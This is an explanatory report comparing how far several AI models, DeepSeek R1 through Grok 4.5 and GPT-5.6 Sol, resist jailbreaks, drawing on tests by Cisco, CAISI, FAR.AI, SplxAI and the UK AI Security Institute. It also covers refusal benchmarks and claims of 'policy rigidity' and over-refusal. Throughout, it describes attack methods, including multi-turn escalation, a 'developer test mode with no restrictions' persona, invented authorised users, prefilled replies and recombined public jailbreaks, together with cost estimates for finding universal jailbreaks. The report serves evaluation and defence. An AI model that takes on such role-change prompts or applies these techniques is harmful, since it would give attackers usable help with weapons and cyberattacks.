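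R1 did have some safeguards. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried three published jailbreak techniques, including Crescendo, on DeepSeek's models. Its post shows DeepSeek refusing a plain request for a phishing email.

In the best-known test of R1, Cisco researchers working with the University of Pennsylvania ran a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically, and it found a working jailbreak for every one of 50 harmful requests. They drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and turned off the randomness in the models' replies to make the results reproducible. The assessment cost less than $50.

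OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than R1, answering 26% of the prompts. SecurityWeek put the other models between 36% and 96%, and the trade publication Capacity attributed the 36% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cisco's test is therefore good evidence that R1 was weaker than o1-preview and Claude, but not that it was weaker than every other model tested. The model at 96% answered 48 of 50 prompts, only two fewer than R1. If two refusals fell at random among the 100 attempts on those two models, R1 would have neither of them about a quarter of the time.

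Cisco also gives no rate for direct requests, so the 100% includes anything R1 would have answered without a jailbreak. The program searched for whatever worked on each request, so the test measured how easily someone can find a jailbreak rather than how well a fixed set of old ones transfers. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". But it tested one finished model, so it couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put little work into refusals.

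Other attacks succeeded much less often. Qualys (2025), another security company, ran jailbreak tests on DeepSeek and reported that it failed over half. DeepSeek also failed 61% of 891 further assessments, doing best on sexual content, a subject on which xAI later made Grok more permissive.

### The CAISI evaluation

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

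NIST's summary doesn't include a rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, but Nous Research had tested R1-0528 on direct requests that leading models usually refuse. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives it a score of 16.7 on Nous's RefusalBench, where a higher score means fewer refusals, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17.67 for GPT-4o. R1-0528 therefore refused direct requests about as often as the Anthropic and OpenAI models. CAISI and Nous used different requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a permissive policy seems unlikely to account for much of the 94%.

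CAISI had a political task as well as a technical one, since its evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. The commerce secretary took the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Biased scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points, but the choice of attack could matter a great deal. American developers may have trained their models specifically against a common jailbreak, in which case a new attack might produce a smaller gap.

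The models may also have had different protection around them. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, writes that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. If it is true of DeepSeek's models, CAISI tested them without outside filters and compared them with at least two American products that may have had some. Ticong's rates also differ somewhat from NIST's, at 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's figures are safer to use because CAISI is part of NIST.

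### A jailbreak inherited by DeepSeek-V4-Pro

R1 lacks a clean measurement, but there is one for a later DeepSeek model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing its wording. The jailbreak claims that the model is in a developer's test mode with no restrictions. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 100% of the requests.

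The jailbreak's effect was therefore 100 percentage points, the largest possible. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, one by inventing a user with special authorisation and the other by writing the start of the model's reply. The public jailbreak also took the least work, about 15 minutes. Struppek and colleagues ran all the tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have blocked the known wording. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep using the jailbreak even if DeepSeek fixes its later models.

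A model can also refuse less and resist jailbreaks better. CAISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but may be more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

### What OpenAI loosened

OpenAI had started to relax its refusal policy before GPT-5. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, the public guide to how its models should behave, to put more weight on letting people explore controversial subjects. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI missed that date. The announcement is the closest OpenAI has come to xAI's kind of promise, but it came two months after GPT-5's launch, so it can't have attracted the first attacks on that model.

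A new kind of safety training, called safe completions, did affect GPT-5 at launch. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this fails. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, and it answered in detail. It refused when they reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

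With safe completions, the training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a limited answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safer alternatives. It then practises on further requests, and a scoring system rewards each answer:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a limited answer gets 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the limited answer. A well-explained refusal can also earn a high score, because useful alternatives count toward helpfulness.

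OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The old policy was to refuse anything too close to a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, while the new one forbids answers that would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, GPT-5 can describe in broad terms how car thieves operate but can't give a detailed method. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, it should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

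To test safe completions, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. This is good evidence that a developer can permit more without making its model less safe in ordinary use. But the requests were not a collection of jailbreaks, and OpenAI was grading its own models.

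SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 puts it roughly level with o3 and GPT-4o on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test. The looser policy apparently didn't weaken GPT-5's resistance to jailbreaks on that test, and the new training didn't clearly improve it.

Limited answers also make refusals harder to count. GPT-5 scored 11.34 on RefusalBench, lower than GPT-4o, which would mean it refused more often despite the looser policy. Some of those refusals may have been limited answers. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question, it apologized, declined to give specifications, and then offered general guidance and a checklist. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that response was a refusal or an answer.

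### Jailbreak claims in GPT-5's first days

OpenAI says it red-teamed GPT-5 for about 5,000 hours before releasing it on 7 August 2025. At least three security companies claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. NeuralTrust combined storytelling with Echo Chamber, the multi-turn method it had used on Grok 4 a month earlier, and got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages. Tenable (2025) got instructions for an explosive. According to SC Media, Tenable's researchers posed as a history student and needed four messages, using a technique similar to Crescendo.

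Both companies therefore used kinds of attack that were already public. Neither reported how many attempts failed, so their results show that GPT-5 could fail but not how often. A Molotov cocktail is also an easy target, because it is simple to make and descriptions are easy to find. Even so, the historical framing doesn't excuse the answer under OpenAI's new policy, which is based on how useful the details would be to someone who wanted to do harm.

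SplxAI, which had also tested Grok 4, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5 and compared it with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figures in the table come from Information Security Buzz, and United Nations University reports all three GPT-5 figures.

| Share of tests failed | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 89% | 71% |
| Basic system prompt | 43% | 19% |
| System prompt strengthened by SplxAI | 45% | 3% |

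GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in every setting, and with so many tests the differences are too large to be chance. SecurityWeek reported SplxAI's conclusion that GPT-4o "remains the most robust model" it had tested. GPT-4o may have done better because OpenAI had more than a year to strengthen it against published attacks, but SplxAI's results can't confirm this. The results also conflict with the StrongREJECT scores, which were about equal for the two models.

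The failures in SplxAI's table include more than harmful answers, because the tests also covered trustworthiness and "business alignment", meaning whether a chatbot serves the purposes of the company that uses it. This may partly explain why the rates differ so much from CAISI's 8% for a group of American models that included GPT-5. CAISI used plainly malicious requests and reported the result for one common technique.

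SplxAI's separate security scores allow a rough comparison with Grok. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 scored 2.4%. In July, Grok 4 had scored 0.3% and GPT-4o 33% in the same setting. If SplxAI used similar tests both times, GPT-5 was almost as weak as Grok 4 without a system prompt, although it was xAI that had promised fewer refusals. A basic system prompt raised GPT-5's score to 43.4%.

### What FAR.AI's testing changed

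FAR.AI found a more serious vulnerability in GPT-5, and OpenAI mitigated it before release. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It judged them stronger than o3's but still bypassed all the safeguards that work in real time. FAR.AI kept the details confidential while it continued to work with OpenAI, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fix was in the model, a classifier or both.

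OpenAI was still looking for jailbreaks in September, when its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one universal jailbreak that would make GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical questions. The Molotov cocktail results have little bearing on GPT-5's biological and chemical safeguards because they involve a much less dangerous subject.

FAR.AI also found a weakness that needed no jailbreak. When it asked leading models to persuade simulated users on subjects such as radicalisation, many of them tried. FAR.AI reported this to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies' next models, including GPT-5, complied with these direct requests much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

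Google's improvement didn't last. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in the same kind of test, while the GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google hadn't advertised Gemini as a chatbot that refuses less, so a chatbot can have high baseline compliance without such a promise.

### Hermes 4 and RefusalBench

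Nous Research released the weights of Hermes 4 in August 2025. The two larger models are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3. Teknium and colleagues describe the family as "neutrally-aligned". They criticise other models for "policy rigidity", a tendency to put rules first even when a prompt is clearly fictional, and name GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as examples.

For RefusalBench, they identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. They put the prompts directly to each model, with no jailbreak, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Answering raises a model's score in 29 of the categories. The other three are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm, where refusing raises it. These are the average scores over five runs, with the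 405-billion-weight version of Hermes 4:

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.13 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.76 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.38 |
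| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.79 |

The smallest Hermes 4 scored even higher, at 74.3 with reasoning, against 42.2 for the Qwen3 model of the same size. Nous's training clearly reduced refusals. Hermes 4's lead over Grok is less certain, because without reasoning Hermes 4 scored lower than Grok 4, and Nous wrote both the prompts and the scoring rules.

The scores closely approximate baseline compliance. If the prompts were spread evenly across the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9 and one that refused nothing would score about 91. Both gpt-oss models score below 9, so either the three categories that reward refusal have fewer prompts than average, or the judge didn't count some cautious replies as refusals. For instance, a sympathetic answer to someone who mentions self-harm may be safe without being a refusal.

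Grok 4's score on Nous's test comes closest to measuring xAI's launch promise, and it suggests that Grok did answer far more of the requests other chatbots decline. In its model card from the same month, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests. The two results are compatible because xAI tested requests with clear criminal intent and Nous tested requests that leading models usually refuse, so Grok 4 could refuse nearly all of the first group and still answer half of the second.

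### What counts as a jailbreak on Hermes 4

Nous wants Hermes 4 to answer most of the requests in RefusalBench. A role-play prompt that gets it to answer one of those requests only removes a refusal that Nous considers a fault, so it isn't a jailbreak.

Nous does reward refusal in three categories. One is human trafficking, so if an old jailbreak got Hermes 4 to help with it, the model would fail by Nous's own standard. A useful test would take requests only from those three categories and try them with and without the jailbreak. The published RefusalBench scores don't show this, because they combine all 32 categories and involve no attacks.

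There is some reason to expect Hermes 4 to have weak resistance to jailbreaks. When Teknium and colleagues changed the label that marks the model's turn in a conversation from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, the model frequently took on a first-person persona with fewer disclaimers. They present this flexibility as a strength, and it may be one for fiction, but a model that adopts characters so readily might also adopt one that ignores its few remaining restrictions.

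| Model | Promise of fewer refusals | Strength of defences | Result under old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | Weak, although the updated version usually refused direct requests | Persona prompts from 2023 worked, and the updated version answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| GPT-5 | Partial: limited answers in place of some refusals | Strongest on weapons of mass destruction, and heavily dependent on the system prompt in SplxAI's tests | Known multi-turn methods worked within a day, but CAISI's common jailbreak got only 8% from the American group |
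| Hermes 4 | Explicit | Few restrictions by design, and removable by anyone with the weights | Nous reports no jailbreak test, and many requests need no jailbreak |

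## The same attacks run on many models in 2026

The launch tests of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Hermes 4 can't be used to rank the models, because each tester chose different attacks and scored them differently. In 2026, several groups each ran one set of attacks on many models. FAR.AI's test is the most useful for understanding Grok, because it also sent the same requests to every model without a jailbreak.

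### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, compares four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The requests covered five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taking most from research papers, code repositories and online communities and adding a few of their own. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request and can work as attacks by themselves, for example by placing the request in a fictional document. Another 21 strengthen an attack without carrying the request, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so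 the researchers tested a sample. A program generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more from blocks that tend to work, without tailoring them to any particular model.

Each domain had 72 requests, and the combinations went through up to three rounds of testing. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72, and the researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

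| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The expert made half as many combinations as the program, so the counts understate the advantage of expertise. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the program's random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both methods did best on the same models and in the same domains, so the expert had not discovered a new kind of weakness. The expert only needed to know which old techniques usually work, and anyone who has followed jailbreaks for a few years can apply that knowledge to a new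 chatbot.

The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok changed more between versions. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many in the other four domains.

An automated judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information that the researchers expected. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels on 600 answers, it had marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Human labelers counted 58 successes among the 206 answers in the sample from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 that the judge had marked as failures. Grok and Gemini therefore probably have more universal jailbreaks than the table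 shows.

The judge's misses matter most in biology, where neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak. The judge missed a third of the successful biology attempts in the sample, so even a jailbreak that always worked might have scored below 75%. Ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did reach that threshold, though. Judge error is much less likely to have hidden weaknesses in the stronger models, because people found no successful jailbreak among 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

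### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. A model fails the standard if known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fail. FAR.AI considers the standard modest because two competitors already resist the attacks with publicly documented kinds of defence.

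Passing the test doesn't make a model secure, because the researchers left out adaptive attacks, in which an attacker sees a refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, described the test as only a minimum that any released model should clear.

There are two other reasons for caution about the ranking. FAR.AI had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5's safeguards, so OpenAI may have had more opportunity to prepare for this style of attack than some competitors did. That could make the comparison a little unfair to xAI, though it doesn't excuse Grok's failures. The leaderboard also doesn't measure false positives, so a model that blocked every chemistry question, including a student's homework, would do very well in that domain.

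### Old mechanisms in new wording

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks instead of copying them. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. They wrote, "What transfers is the underlying mechanism, adapted to a fresh construction." Adversa AI avoided the DAN prompt in 2024 because it, too, expected developers to patch well-known prompts.

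They didn't run the original prompts for comparison, so this is only an expectation. The earlier cases support it for OpenAI, which seems to have blocked the best-known machine-optimised string, but not for DeepSeek, because an unaltered public jailbreak worked on its V4-Pro model.

The difference between exact copies and rewritten attacks may explain why two results for Grok 4.5 from July 2026 conflict. xAI reported that the model answered only 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak, while FAR.AI found hundreds of combinations that each worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. Both results can be right if xAI tested mostly jailbreaks that it had already trained Grok to refuse. The requests and scoring also differed. xAI's figure is an average over many attacks, but averaging can't account for most of the gap, because more than three quarters of the combinations from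 FAR.AI's expert were universal jailbreaks.

### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what they had spent on random search for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total of about $3,700, and for Gemini, 18 at $278 each implies about $5,000.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the successful combinations may be small variations on the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If it passes, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable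 confidence. The expected cost is:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first test. N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. D corrects for duplication and is 1 if the successful combinations share no building blocks, rising as they share more.

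Suppose 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the first test, and 50 should pass both. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and tries 20 combinations before finding one that works. If an attempt costs five cents and D is 2, the expected cost is 17.5 × 20 × 2 × $0.05, or $35.

FAR.AI also calculated the cost for an attacker who skips the first test and runs every combination on all 103 requests:

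| Domain | Grok 4.5, with first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with first test | Grok 4.5, without it | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $719 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | $838 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $925 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | $954 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

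Outside biology, Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini by every method, but the prices are not very stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and gives a cost of $24, calculated by simple division. In the table, the cyber cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok had universal jailbreaks.

When the search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers therefore estimate how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding one. If each combination has a probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. They replace W with 3, which for 1,000 random combinations means assuming that about three work. This gives a lower bound on the cost of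 about $14,200, with 95% confidence.

The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Another 1,000 failed attempts would roughly double it without any change in the model. The bound is also the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure.

The comparison between models has another problem. The bound stays close to $14,000 whether the attacker's first test uses one request or 30, so it probably includes the cost of all 103 requests on every combination. An attacker who dropped each failed combination after eight requests would pay about $1,100 for the same search. If so, the bound should be compared with the two columns without a first test. It is about 15 times Grok's cost in cyber, but only 2.3 times Gemini's. The true gaps could be much larger, since the cost for the stronger models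 has no known upper limit. But FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold difference by comparing the $14,200 bound with the $58 average, which it calculated differently.

### How much Grok answers without a jailbreak

Adversa AI had to change its questions for Grok in 2024 because Grok answered the original ones directly. FAR.AI's baseline test shows that such direct answers explain very little of Grok 4.5's result. FAR.AI asked each model all 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests (4.2%), Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

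Without a jailbreak, Grok's answer rate was highest for radiological and nuclear threats, where it answered seven of 72 requests. A jailbreak had to work on at least 54 to count as universal, so it raised the number answered by at least 47, or 65 percentage points. The increase was larger in the other domains.

All 15 of Grok's direct answers were to requests from one of FAR.AI's two sets of 180 requests. The requests in that set are technical and don't mention a purpose, although experts reviewed them to remove any with an ordinary legitimate use. In the other set, the wording makes the harmful purpose obvious. This pattern fits xAI's use of clear intent as the test for refusing.

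The researchers also asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse these requests. Grok said yes, or blocked the question, for 359 of the 360. A difference in policy is therefore unlikely to explain hundreds of jailbreaks, though this doesn't prove that xAI's policy forbids every request. FAR.AI didn't test subjects such as crude humour or sexual content, where xAI does allow more than its competitors.

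The filters outside the model seem to matter more. When the researchers made direct requests about biology, Grok's filter blocked about 82% before the model began to answer, and Gemini's blocked about 99%. Biology is also the only domain in which neither model had a universal jailbreak. Both companies' filters blocked few requests about explosives or cyberattacks, and both models failed there. But filtering before the answer begins doesn't fully explain the results. Grok's filter blocked 39% of chemistry requests, yet the model still had universal jailbreaks in that domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's filter blocked fewer than 3%, and the model resisted every universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes further classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through, which may explain its resistance.

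Gemini's failure matters for judging the effect of xAI's promise of fewer refusals, because Google made no such promise and Gemini refused almost every direct request. Even so, nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks against it. A strict refusal policy can therefore be easy to get around.

Grok still did worse than Gemini, and the difference between 63 and 18 successes in 1,000 tries is too large to be chance. A comparison of four models can't show whether a permissive approach contributed to that difference, because the two companies differ in many other ways, including how much of each domain their filters cover. Timm and colleagues credit the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. That explanation fits both Gemini's result and Grok's, which the promise of fewer refusals can't do.

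### One prompt on 23 models

Another study tested a single jailbreak on several generations of models. In September 2025, a researcher who was using a prompt to generate artificial examples of misbehaving AI agents realised that minor changes could turn it into a jailbreak. The researcher got the jailbreak working reliably on one model in two or three hours, and within about three days had confirmed that it worked without adjustment on three of four leading models. Every technique in the prompt was already public, but the researcher has not released the prompt.

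The later test covered 23 models from seven providers, with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher asked each request directly and under the jailbreak, and counted an answer only if it received the maximum StrongREJECT score. These are the success rates with the models' reasoning turned off or at its minimum:

| Developer | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
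| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: about 20% |

Newer models did better at these three companies but not at DeepSeek, where all the models, including the recent V4-Pro, answered about 100% of the requests under the jailbreak.

Reasoning usually helped models resist the jailbreak. Turning it on cut the success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 and from about 20% to zero on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead accepted the jailbreak at once and used the extra reasoning to work out a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning made the later Gemini 3 and 3.1 models safer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 19 of 29 cyber requests with reasoning on, down from 26 with it off.

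Claude Opus 4.6 answered no requests under the jailbreak, but this 0% rate understates what it will answer. It answered 15 of the direct requests, mostly with a note that the information was already public.

Grok models became much more resistant during the study. When the researcher first tried the prompt, between September and November 2025, Grok 4 was one of the models on which it worked most reliably. In later tests, Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer. The researcher also noticed that Grok's visible reasoning now often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before a refusal. Older Grok models had also become more resistant, which suggests that xAI added safeguards to models it had already released.

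This is reasonable evidence of new safeguards against biological requests, and FAR.AI supports it with the finding that the biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5. It is weaker evidence that Grok had become hard to jailbreak in general. The researcher began reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025, and xAI may have fixed that particular attack, although nobody has confirmed this. A specific fix is plausible because Grok 4.5 almost completely resisted this prompt but failed against hundreds of other combinations of public techniques in FAR.AI's tests.

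### Single messages and longer conversations

FAR.AI's attacks used a single message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. Cisco tested how much more an attacker can achieve over a longer conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 closed models from five companies. Cisco sent the models roughly 30,000 single-turn prompts in total and ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, which used methods such as role-play, splitting up a request and gradual escalation.

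| Model | Success rate with one message | Success rate over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Not given | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

The order is broadly the same as FAR.AI's, although the models are earlier. Grok was the weakest, Gemini also did badly, and the Claude and GPT models were considerably stronger. Two groups using different attacks and judges are unlikely to have reached broadly the same order by chance.

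The gap between single-turn and multi-turn results varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose about ninefold over several turns, so it must have been under 3% with one message. Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 55 percentage points. For all three Amazon Nova models, attacks succeeded less often over several turns than with one message. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a customer comparing only single-turn results would have ranked it far too low.

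Grok 4.1 Fast resists attacks much better with reasoning on, but Help Net Security reports that it runs without reasoning by default, so many users get the weaker version. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which should have been close to its most secure. If reasoning helps Grok 4.5 as much as it helped the earlier model, customers who lower the setting are easier targets than the leaderboard suggests.

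### The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything FAR.AI tried, but the UK AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to look for software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, and they didn't seem to make the model any less capable. The institute's results come from OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security company Penligent.

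The main difference is the effort put into each attack. FAR.AI ran a fixed list of 1,500 combinations on every model and didn't revise them when they failed. The institute's testers worked on one system for hours at a time, and presumably changed their attacks in response to what it refused. In February 2026 the institute (AISI) also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues say they left it out because searching repeatedly against a live model would have cost too much across so many attacks and requests.

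The date of FAR.AI's test could also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had published the system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported before release. But the institute expected further red teaming to find similar methods, so the fixes probably didn't remove the underlying weakness.

The institute had also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It took six hours and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among its 1,500 combinations either.

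OpenAI's system card suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the safeguards around it. Without the full set of production safeguards, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5 against OpenAI's own multi-turn jailbreaks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that, without API-level safeguards, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, a far larger effort than FAR.AI's, and expects to keep searching while the model is in use.

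Safeguards that take experts hours to break are an improvement on earlier ones. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Recombining existing jailbreaks is enough to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests together imply that the same approach would probably fail on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a skilled team could succeed within a day.

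### Results for newer models

F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, regularly updates CASI, an index of model security in which higher scores are better. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08. In August, F5 Labs (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's ranking.

Grok later rose to third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. xAI may have strengthened Grok's safeguards considerably between versions. But scores can also move by several points without a change of model name, as when Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 93.08 to 98.00 after July. That movement is too small to explain Grok's rise, but xAI could have trained Grok against the kinds of attack that F5 Labs uses. Running FAR.AI's combinations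 on Grok 4.7 would show whether the improvement extends to other attacks.

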